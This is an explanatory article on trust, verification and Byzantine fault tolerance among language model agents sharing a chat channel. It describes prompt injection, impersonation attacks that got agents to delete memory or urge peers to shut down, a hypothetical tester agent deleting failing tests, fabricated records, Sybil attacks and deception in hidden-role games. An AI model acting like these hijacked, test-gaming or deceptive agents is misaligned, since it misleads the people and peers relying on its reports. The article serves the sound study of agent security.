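# Trust and verification among language model agents that share a communication channel

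## What does trust mean among agents that share a channel?

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, in a loop with tools and a memory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. Because the loop repeats automatically, an agent can edit files, run programs and send messages without a person approving each step.

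People increasingly put several language model agents to work together, and the agents need a way to tell each other what they have found and done. Often they use a shared channel, meaning a message board, group chat or forum that every member can read and post to. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a public experiment that began with four agents. Its members share a goal, have their own memory files and computers, and talk through a group chat. The other agents on a channel are an agent's peers. They have no formal authority over it, and it cannot see their internal workings. It has to rely mostly on their posts, some of which will be wrong. Trust and verification among agents concern which posts an agent should act on, which it should check first, and how it can identify an unreliable member.

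### Why use a group at all

Agents usually share a channel so that they can divide the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new. With one model, the group found 266 flaws over a run of 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents working alone, each on its own part of the code, found 21 over 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds were in code that the lone agents had not been assigned to search, and on the same code the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token. Anthropic considers the methods complementary because only 12 flaws were found by both, though that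 is more than half of what the lone agents found. The clearer advantage of the forum is that its agents built themselves tools, specialised, and moved to wherever flaws were easiest to find.

Groups of agents also bring together knowledge that no single owner has. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes rescue robots from separate agencies, or supply-chain agents from rival firms, that could work together while each owner keeps its data private. Such cooperation is still mostly at the planning stage. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted for the Australian government in 2026 had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding software in which one agent assigns sub-tasks to others.

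### How a peer's message reaches an agent

A language model produces each step from its context, which is the text it has been given. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, tool results and posts from the channel. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that these parts form one continuous sequence, and that only the markers between them show which is which. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps them separate. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model has no reliable way to establish whose instruction it is reading, based on two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had email accounts and shared chat servers.

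A peer's post can affect an agent in different ways. "The tests fail on line 40" is evidence about a program, while "Please rerun the tests" is a request, which the agent may grant or decline. A post can also contain a disguised instruction, such as a sentence in the middle of a pasted error log telling any agent that reads it to drop its task and do something else.

Developers try to resolve conflicts between instructions by ranking their sources. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a ranking in which the system prompt comes first, then the user, then the earlier conversation, then tool results. This ranking doesn't settle what counts as an instruction. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, an outsider emails to ask when a company will release its next model. If the user has asked for a summary of new mail, the agent only has to report the email. But if the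 user has asked the agent to answer new mail, the same email implies an instruction to disclose the date, and the agent has to notice that its system prompt forbids this.

Their ranking has no level for peer agents. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) treats messages from outside as third-party content, which may inform the work but cannot authorise a departure from the user's task. An agent that ignored every instruction in such content would fail at ordinary tasks. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks for a confirmation code from the user's inbox. Ignoring every instruction would do more harm in a team, because agents that never do what a peer asks cannot divide up work.

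### What the channel allows

How much an agent can trust a post depends partly on the medium. Anyone can join an open forum, and Ko and colleagues expect many groups to form on the spot and admit unvetted newcomers. Even a closed membership list helps only if the names on it reliably identify the members. On the chat service Discord, users can change their display name at will, but their account number stays the same. One of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent compared account numbers and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, with no record of the earlier exchange, the agent accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request.

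Private messages create a further problem because they allow equivocation, in which a member tells one colleague one thing and another the opposite. Equivocation affects how many bad members a group can tolerate. On a board that everyone reads, all members would see both versions.

It also matters whether a text can change after agents start relying on it. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent, Ash, that agreed to write a "constitution" for its chat server with a researcher who was not its owner. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. New "holidays" soon appeared in it, with instructions for how to behave on each. Ash followed them, even trying to get other agents to shut down, and shared the link with another agent without being asked. These are single cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

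A member that keeps the same name can earn a reputation over time, and *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes software that keeps a running trust record for each agent. The record is of little use if the agent behind the name soon disappears. Reid and colleagues point out that agent identities are transient, so the threat of dismissal does not restrain agents as it does human employees. Anthropic similarly says that agents arrive with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them.

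### Trust and verification

An agent trusts a peer when it acts on the peer's word without checking it. Philosophers usually add that trusting someone means accepting a risk of being let down. Monitoring the peer reduces that risk, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beyond some point monitoring begins to replace trust. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word, so it is a substitute for trust.

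That last condition is easy to miss. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents checked by messaging that same account. The person using it replied that they were still the agents' creator, and both agents took this as settling the question. Their conclusion was correct, but the reply was not good evidence for it, because a thief would have said the same thing.

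An agent can have decent grounds for trusting a peer without checking the claim at hand. Reid and colleagues name three: the agent knows where the peer comes from, a third party vouches for it, or it has behaved well so far. Good behaviour is the easiest of these to fake. Trusting nobody can also lead to mistakes, because an agent may need facts that only its peers hold. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, in areas such as hiring or investment, and distributed the facts so that those known to every member favoured the worse option. To choose correctly, a member had to share a fact that only it held, and the others had to accept it on trust. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models between 17% and 36%.

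When an agent checks a message, it may be asking who is speaking, whether the claim is true, or whether the speaker may give this order. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that asks a colleague to refund $120 to a customer, adding that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order and that the refund tests passed. If the request is signed with a cryptographic code that only the holder of a private key could have produced, the colleague learns who sent it and nothing else, since an agent can sign a lie with its own key. To learn whether the tests passed, the colleague needs a record that someone other than the sender made. Even a true record can mislead. Ghosh built a system that demands such records and tried 712 false claims on it. It accepted ten, all citing a real event that a later one had undone, such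 as a test run that passed before the code changed. Ghosh also distinguishes "unproven" claims from "failed" ones. A group that confuses the two will end up accusing honest members who merely lack proof.

Authority is a separate matter, because Alice's approval may be genuine and still cover only this order, up to this sum, for the next hour. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that uses its permission on behalf of another agent that lacks it, assuming that somebody must have approved the request. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt.

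### Four kinds of unreliable member

An unreliable member is one whose messages the others should not take at face value. It may be mistaken, or it may be hijacked, most often by prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a post. It succeeds when the agent follows the planted instructions as if they were real, which can happen because both kinds reach the model in the same stream. A member may also be a rule-breaker, which shares the group's goal but cheats to reach it, or an infiltrator, which hides an aim opposed to the group's or is an outsider posing as a member.

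Suppose five agents are repairing an online shop's checkout program, which sometimes charges customers twice. One plans, two write code, one tests and one reviews, and they talk over a group chat. The tester posts, "All tests pass on the new version. Safe to release."

If the tester is mistaken, perhaps because it ran the tests on an old copy, its post looks exactly like a correct report. Any colleague who reruns the tests on the current version will see them fail, and the tester will probably correct itself. It is best to rerun them early. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent in the AI Village invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

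Now suppose the tester had opened a customer's bug report in which an outsider had planted an instruction to announce success. The tester's name and account are genuine, so an identity check finds nothing wrong. Rerunning the tests shows that the announcement is false but not why. To find the cause, someone has to look at what the tester read just before it posted. The cause matters because a replacement that opens the same bug report may do the same thing. Hijacking and error can also overlap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that planted data can mislead an agent even when it follows no planted instruction, in which case the agent makes a mistake that someone else intended.

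The rule-breaking tester has the same goal as the other agents, to finish the repair, but it has deleted the one test that kept failing. From outside it looks quick and productive. Its post saying that the tests pass is literally true, and a colleague who reruns them will get the same result. The colleague can catch the problem by comparing the test files with the originals or by running new tests that the tester has never seen.

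An infiltrator may not need to alter the tests. Suppose the repair works, but the new version also copies customers' addresses to an outside server, and the tester vouches for it to get it released. No test checks for that copying, so the reviewer would have to read the change and work out what each line is for. The tester's record is little help, since an infiltrator has every reason to behave well until then. If the infiltrator is an outsider using the tester's name, the reviewer can detect this more easily, by checking the account number or asking the real tester through a different channel.

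The most obvious check catches the mistaken tester and the hijacked one but misses the rule-breaker and the infiltrator. "Safe to release" is close to an order, so the group can also decide that no tester may give it alone, a precaution that does not require knowing which kind of tester is involved.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

A group of agents can also fail even if each member would pass inspection alone. Ko and colleagues argue that an agent that is harmless in isolation may leak secrets or break its owner's rules once it receives messages from an untrusted peer. They say existing safeguards mostly assume either one agent or a team under a single owner. Organisations often have no common authority that can confirm identities, which makes impersonation easier. Once a model has processed a text, it retains no internal label showing where the text came from, and each firm keeps its own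 logs. If one firm's agent passes on a false but plausible figure, another firm's agent may act on it, and nobody can easily trace the decision back to its source. A joint task can also fail without an attacker if two agents each withhold information to benefit their owners.

The position paper reasons from plausible scenarios and other people's experiments, and its call to pause large-scale deployment until all seven problems have solutions goes further than that evidence supports. Its central claim has held up better. Ash's link passed from one agent to another inside a single laboratory, with no rival firms involved.

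Anthropic's experiments show another difficulty, unrelated to ownership, which is that agents built on the same model tend to act alike. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a shared program. Mixing models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. One agent's agreement with another is therefore weak evidence that the other is right. In the checkout example, a second agent adds very little evidence by reading the tester's report and finding it convincing, and a good deal more by rerunning the tests.

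## How many bad members can a group tolerate in theory?

A group that cannot identify its unreliable members can still try to outvote them. Computer scientists worked out the limits of this approach decades before language models, for systems in which several processors compute the same result and vote on it. The limits depend on how messages travel, and most of all on whether one member can send conflicting messages to different members.

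### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) posed the question as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends the others, the lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal generals need a procedure that ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal. Researchers now use "Byzantine" for any member that may behave arbitrarily, whether from malice or malfunction.

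Three generals cannot tolerate even one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack, so it has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey a "retreat" order whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore tell one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things.

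Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard, and each then follows the majority of the three versions it holds. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one, so it follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same decision, which is "retreat" if no version has a majority.

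A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so ten members can tolerate three traitors but not four. The proof for larger groups reuses the case of three. For example, if six generals could handle two traitors, then three generals could each act out the parts of two of the six, and a single traitor among the three would control only two parts. The procedure for six would then work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. Accepting approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not lower the requirement.

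The procedure also requires many more messages as the number of traitors grows, because the lieutenants have to relay what others relayed to them. Ten generals guarding against three traitors need 3,609 messages to pass on a single order.

The result assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members notice when an expected message doesn't come. If members of a chat server identify each other by display name, and one member can take another's, the second assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

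### Signed messages and shared boards

The three generals fail because neither lieutenant can prove what the commander said. Signed messages solve this problem if nobody can forge the commander's signature and each lieutenant forwards the signed original. A commander who sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other is then exposed, because each lieutenant sees both signed orders. They still don't know which order to obey, but a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when in doubt, leads them to the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the loyal generals can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are.

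With signed messages, a group can tolerate any number of dishonest members when passing on one member's message, but not when voting on what to do. If six members of a group of ten are dishonest and all sign a statement that the checkout repair works, the signatures prove only that those six said so. The four honest members will agree about who voted for what, but they will still be outvoted.

A board that everyone reads identically prevents equivocation without cryptography. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) point out in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* that equivocation takes three parties: a liar and two honest members who hear different things. When a group must settle on a value that one of its honest members proposed, a shared broadcast channel lowers the group size needed to tolerate f bad members from more than 3f to more than 2f, so ten members can tolerate four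 bad ones. Rabin and Ben-Or proved that this limit is exact, according to *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019). The group still needs an honest majority because, if five honest members post "release" and five dishonest ones post "wait", a reader cannot tell which half is honest.

Real boards fall short of this ideal. The lower requirement assumes that messages arrive within a known time, but agents read a board at different moments, and a member that has posted nothing may be slow or deliberately silent. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) studies what a ban on equivocation achieves. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough* (2021) explains the paper's theorem for networks without time limits. In such networks, a group still needs at least 3f + 1 members if it only prevents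 equivocation, or if it only has proof that one member can pass on to another, such as a signature. Editable texts, such as the "constitution" that Ash followed, are a further weakness, because an agent that reads one before an edit and an agent that reads it afterward have in effect received different messages.

A claim on a shared board can still be false. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty radar that supplies meaningless readings to a set of processors. Their procedure can guarantee only that all the processors use the same reading. In the checkout example, every colleague may read the same report that all tests pass, but the tests may fail.

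### One party, many names

These limits are numbers of members, but an agent on a channel sees only names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an entity, which is an actual participant, from an identity, the name under which it appears. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a board with ten names can tolerate three bad members. One outsider that controls four of the names exceeds that limit alone, even though six of the seven entities present are honest.

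Signatures do not help here, since anyone can generate as many keys as they like. A signing scheme, like the one some agents built for themselves in 2026, can show that two posts were signed with the same key, but not that two keys belong to different parties.

Douceur considered a group without an authority that certifies identities, and assumed unusually favorable conditions in which every message reaches everyone. Two newcomers can prove they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at once. A party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If the group tests newcomers one after another, a single party can pass as any number of them, because it can reuse the same computer.

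Attackers can also exploit a system in which existing members vouch for new ones. If four vouchers are enough for admission, four bad members can admit an unlimited number of false names. Even one weak outsider can get several names admitted if honest vouchers don't coordinate their tests. With 40 honest members, it can present a different name to each set of four at a different time and gain ten names, each with four honest vouchers.

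Douceur concluded that large systems without a central authority cannot prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. An operator who assigns every agent's account is such an authority, but an open forum usually has none. Puzzles look like an especially weak defense among language model agents, because an owner who can run one agent can generally pay to run several, each able to do whatever a genuine newcomer could. An attacker can also use the extra agents to take control of a jury that decides which members to expel.

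### When a majority is right

Agreement is useful only if the group agrees on something true. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet considered a vote between two possible answers in which each voter is right with the same probability and the voters err independently. He showed that if this probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows.

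If five checkers are each right 80% of the time, all five are right in about 33% of cases, exactly four in 41%, and exactly three in 20%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. The theorem also implies that when each checker is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single checker. Five checkers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority in only 32% of cases.

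If four of the five good checkers copy the first one's answer, the majority vote is still only 80% accurate. The copied vote may look more convincing than an independent one because it is always unanimous. Five independent checkers with 80% accuracy all agree in only about a third of cases, but when they do, they are right 99.9% of the time. An agent that counts votes on a board therefore needs to know how its peers reached their answers.

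Most groups fall between full independence and pure copying. Statisticians measure where a group falls by its effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. The correlation is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns repeated attempts by a model at competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent votes.

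### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have the same training, so they share gaps and habits. Running the model again changes the random choices it makes while writing, but not what it has learned. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected the answers before the agents had any contact with each other. Across the questions, the errors of two answers by the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the formula above, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimators.

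Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7%. If each model's errors had no consistent direction on any question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only a small part of their shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not settle on a cause but list similar training text as one possibility. The models were small, and estimation tasks encourage guessing, so the correlation may be lower on other tasks.

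Mixing different models helps somewhat. In the same data, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which still makes thirty of them worth fewer than two independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine larger models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, often by a narrow margin, so some of these errors are debatable. On two other sets of questions, the majority fell short of independent judges by less, 14 and 8 percentage points.

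*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results on a test with a firmer answer key. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

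Better models may not solve this. The 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them.

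Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used models' internal activity to infer their judgements of fixed claims, then compared the judgements in pairs. With one inference method, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% against 9.8%, and with another method it was slightly higher. This overlap depends on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation, so two accurate models from the same family can share fewer mistakes than two less accurate models from different families.

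Gorbett and colleagues also propose asking both models about a claim and its opposite, a check that needs no answer key. If both models accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must share an error. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Shared errors also weaken the Byzantine limits. A group of ten that can tolerate three faulty members is safe when faults occur one or two at a time. But if all ten run on the same model, a question that exposes a gap in its training can make them all faulty at once.

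### The arithmetic of suspicion

A group may also try to find its bad members and ignore them. It then has to judge how strongly a suspicious sign indicates a bad member, which depends as much on how rare bad members are as on how reliable the sign is.

Suppose one of ten members is an infiltrator, and that 80% of infiltrators and 10% of honest members show a certain cue, such as pressing for release before the tests finish. On average, 0.8 infiltrators and 0.9 honest members (10% of nine) will show it, so a member who shows the cue has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%, chance of being the infiltrator. A group that expelled everyone who showed the cue would, on average, lose slightly more honest members than infiltrators. There is also a 61% chance that at least one honest member shows it.

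A second cue with the same frequencies makes accusations more reliable. Before any cue, the odds that a given member is the infiltrator are 1 to 9. Each cue is eight times as common among infiltrators, so it multiplies the odds by eight. One cue raises them to 8 to 9, and two raise them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%, so about one accusation in eight would still be false.

The calculation works only if the cues are independent both among honest members and among infiltrators. An honest agent in a hurry may press for release and also write unusually short reports. If haste caused both, the second observation adds little evidence, and in the extreme case the probability stays at 47%. Similarly, accusations from two agents that run on the same model and read the same post are worth little more than one accusation.

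The share of infiltrators in the group matters just as much. If one member in a hundred is an infiltrator, a member that shows the cue once has only a 7.5% chance of being the infiltrator, so an agent that treats the cue as proof will accuse the wrong member more than 90% of the time. In the group of ten, a member that doesn't show the cue has about a 2.4% chance of being the infiltrator, down from 10%, so the cue is more reliable for clearing members than for identifying the infiltrator.

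### Experiments with language model agents

The Byzantine limits define when a suitable procedure exists, but they don't guarantee that a group will follow one. Language model agents that simply talk to each other have no fixed procedure, and experiments in 2026 tested how they perform without one.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, all agents posted a proposal with a justification and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, run on two small Qwen3 models, played 600 games without an adversary. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one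 in 15.8%. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

The researchers then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest agents running on the larger model. Every message went to all members, so equivocation was impossible, and even four bad members in twelve were within the theoretical limit for a shared board. A single adversary made agreement much rarer. Most failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents seldom settled on a corrupted number. With four adversaries, the voting rule contributed to the timeouts, because if the adversaries withheld their votes, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop a game.

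A similar game suggests that much of the difficulty is in getting the agents to agree. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) used 15 honest agents running on a very small Llama model, and counted a game as a success if they all ended with the same number. In theory, such a group can tolerate up to seven adversaries. In one set of ten games per condition, the agents succeeded in 70% of games with no adversaries, 10% with two and 30% with four. With six adversaries, they failed in every game, even when they had 30 rounds.

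Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter. Before each agent saw the proposals, a program removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were adversaries. The success rate rose to around 100%. It also reached 100% when the program always removed six from each end, regardless of the number of adversaries. With no adversaries, removing six from each end raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, so the filter must have been correcting a weakness of the honest agents. The adversaries were told to push towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could get past it by proposing numbers within the honest range.

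Deception matters more when agents have to rely on each other's promises. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents repeatedly chose between a joint hunt and a safe option. The hunt was worth ten points each if all four joined and nothing otherwise, and the safe option was worth three. Before choosing, each agent broadcast one word. One of the four was an adversary that always announced it would join and never did, so the hunt could not succeed. The honest agents chose the hunt 98% of the time in the first round, 43% after seeing the betrayal, and 50% on average over the five rounds. Agents built on some models switched to the safe option for good, while those built on others kept trying the hunt and earned less than a fifth as much. The lie worked for one round, and the later losses came from agents that kept cooperating with a member they had seen break its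 word.

Warnings can be harmful too. El Mir and colleagues tested a group of four agents with no adversary, in which each agent could see only its two neighbours' messages. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when the instructions mentioned this restriction, and in 100% when they didn't. The instructions also differed in whether they gave the number of players, so mentioning the restriction may not explain the whole difference. But Berdoz and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Their larger model reached agreement in 59.1% of games when its instructions said that adversaries might be present, and in 75.4% when they didn't, although no adversary took part.

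In other groups, the agents converge easily but may converge on a wrong answer. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven agents answer questions together: four strong ones, two weaker ones, and an adversary that gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence in them. An existing protocol gave more weight to answers from agents that reported more confidence, so the adversary could raise the weight of its own answers. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy under this protocol fell from 69% to 14%, even though one adversary in seven is few by classical standards.

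Lee and colleagues replaced the reported confidence with a score that each agent computed from the content of its peers' answers. Each agent could discard up to three answers that it rated below its own. Accuracy stayed at 69.5%. On 100 mathematics problems, the older protocol lost about ten points and the new one lost none. The scores come from language models, so an agent would probably miss an error that it shares with a peer.

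Agents can also agree too early even when none of them is lying. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified records of failed group work, including 2,677 in which the group made its decision in a flawed way. In 1,913 of these, the agents settled too early or followed the majority without checking the answer independently. In 1,053, they agreed because others agreed, or treated the consensus as evidence.

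## Can agents identify a hidden adversary from its messages?

A group that cannot safely outvote its bad members may try to find and remove them. Researchers mostly study this with hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. *Carrot-Parsnip*, which proposes a very simple game of this kind, describes the two sides as an uninformed majority and an informed minority. The minority has to deceive the majority, which has to detect the deception. The members of the minority are infiltrators, but everyone knows from the start that they are present.

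### How a hidden-role game works

Several studies use text versions of the video game *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who have small tasks to finish around a spaceship. One or more are impostors, who try to kill crewmates without witnesses. A program assigns the roles in secret, and each player sees only what happens nearby. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject a player. The crewmates win if they finish every task or eject every impostor. The impostors win if they kill enough crewmates to make the two groups equal in number.

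The researchers know every player's role, so they can compare the number of correct votes with the number expected from random voting. With five crewmates and two impostors, a crewmate who votes at random for one of the other six players picks an impostor a third of the time. If all seven players vote at random, only two in seven ejections (about 29%) remove an impostor, because the impostors' votes mostly go to crewmates.

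Agents can beat chance at finding the adversary in a simple enough game. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games in which three of four players receive the same secret word and the fourth receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who has the odd one. Impostors' win rates ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%. Ejecting one player at random would spare the impostor 75% of the time, so the groups apparently learned something from the descriptions. But the task is unusually easy because any accurate description of the odd word is a clue.

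In *Hoodwinked*, an early test of this kind, O'Gara (2023) had agents running on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look for a killer among themselves. He found evidence that the agents could both deceive and detect lies.

### What impostors say and whom the others suspect

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, controlling every player. They ran each of 11 set-ups 100 times, with four to eight players and up to three impostors. Each meeting had three rounds of discussion and a private vote on whom to eject. A tie ejected nobody, and the game revealed the role of any ejected player.

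Google's Gemini model sorted the misleading statements by type. Evasion, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," made up 91.2% of them. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were missing or unreadable. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while the human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

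Lies may have been rare partly because the players seldom made factual claims. About 98% of what they said at meetings was suggestions and requests, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Factual claims made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates'. Evasion was more frequent in games with more ejections, although a longer game has more time for both. No type of deception predicted which side won.

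The impostors won substantially more games than the crews. Crews that ejected more players won more often, but crews that talked more did not. Milkowski and Weninger don't report how many of the ejected players were impostors. The link between ejections and victory doesn't show how accurately the crews voted, because a crew that wins by voting must have ejected every impostor, however many innocent players it also ejected.

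In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) measured false accusations in the party game Werewolf. They ran 100 games, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player each night. After every public statement, the other players judged whether it was deceptive. On average, 60.1% of them judged a werewolf's statement deceptive, compared with 49.8% for a villager's. But the figures were slightly higher for the seer (61.8%) and the doctor (60.5%), who are both on the villagers' side. At the end of the games, villagers were on average less suspicious of werewolves (46.0%) than of the seer (53.7%) or the doctor (51.7%). The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no declared winner.

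Agarwal and colleagues also report that players were right 71–73% of the time when they called a statement deceptive, and that 52% of all their judgements were correct. In the study's detailed results, speakers labelled more than two thirds of their own statements deceptive, including 107 of the 150 made by villagers. A player that called every statement deceptive would therefore have been right about as often as these players were when they made an accusation, and more often than they were overall. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), villagers labelled at most 7% of their own statements deceptive, so speakers' labels seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

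### Are models better at deceiving than at detecting?

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared 18 models over 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. Each model received one Elo rating for its games as an impostor and another for its games as a crewmate. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one.

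Some of the models, including "reasoning" models such as DeepSeek R1, were trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, which rewards successful results. These models were much better impostors than the others. As crewmates, they were about as good as smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI has improved deception more than detection.

The ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show that any one model deceives better than it detects. The game may also hide differences in detection. A crewmate is one of five and an impostor is one of two, so a model's skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate, which alone would push the crewmate ratings closer together. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone.

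*The Traitors* reports a similar imbalance. GPT-4o deceived others better than two other models did but was also unusually easy to deceive, though this result rests on ten runs per model. Mirakhor (2026) uses an *Among Us* benchmark, covering 21 model families and more than 8,700 games, to address the problem of inferring deception from wins. Agents state their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, so the benchmark can distinguish an impostor that changed the others' minds from one that won in some other way.

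### Traitors in working teams

A few experiments put the adversary into a team working on a shared task. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, that shared a computer and communicated through files. They had to simulate three families of random networks, analyse the results and write a scientific report. One agent coordinated, one audited the others' work, three ran simulations, and one did the analysis and writing.

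In six of the eleven runs, one agent was secretly given instructions that would corrupt the study, such as removing outliers on one side only. The other five runs were controls. The model refused direct instructions to commit fraud, so the secret instructions presented the distortions as scientific standards. The saboteur was therefore deceived, and resembled a hijacked member of the group more than an infiltrator with its own aim.

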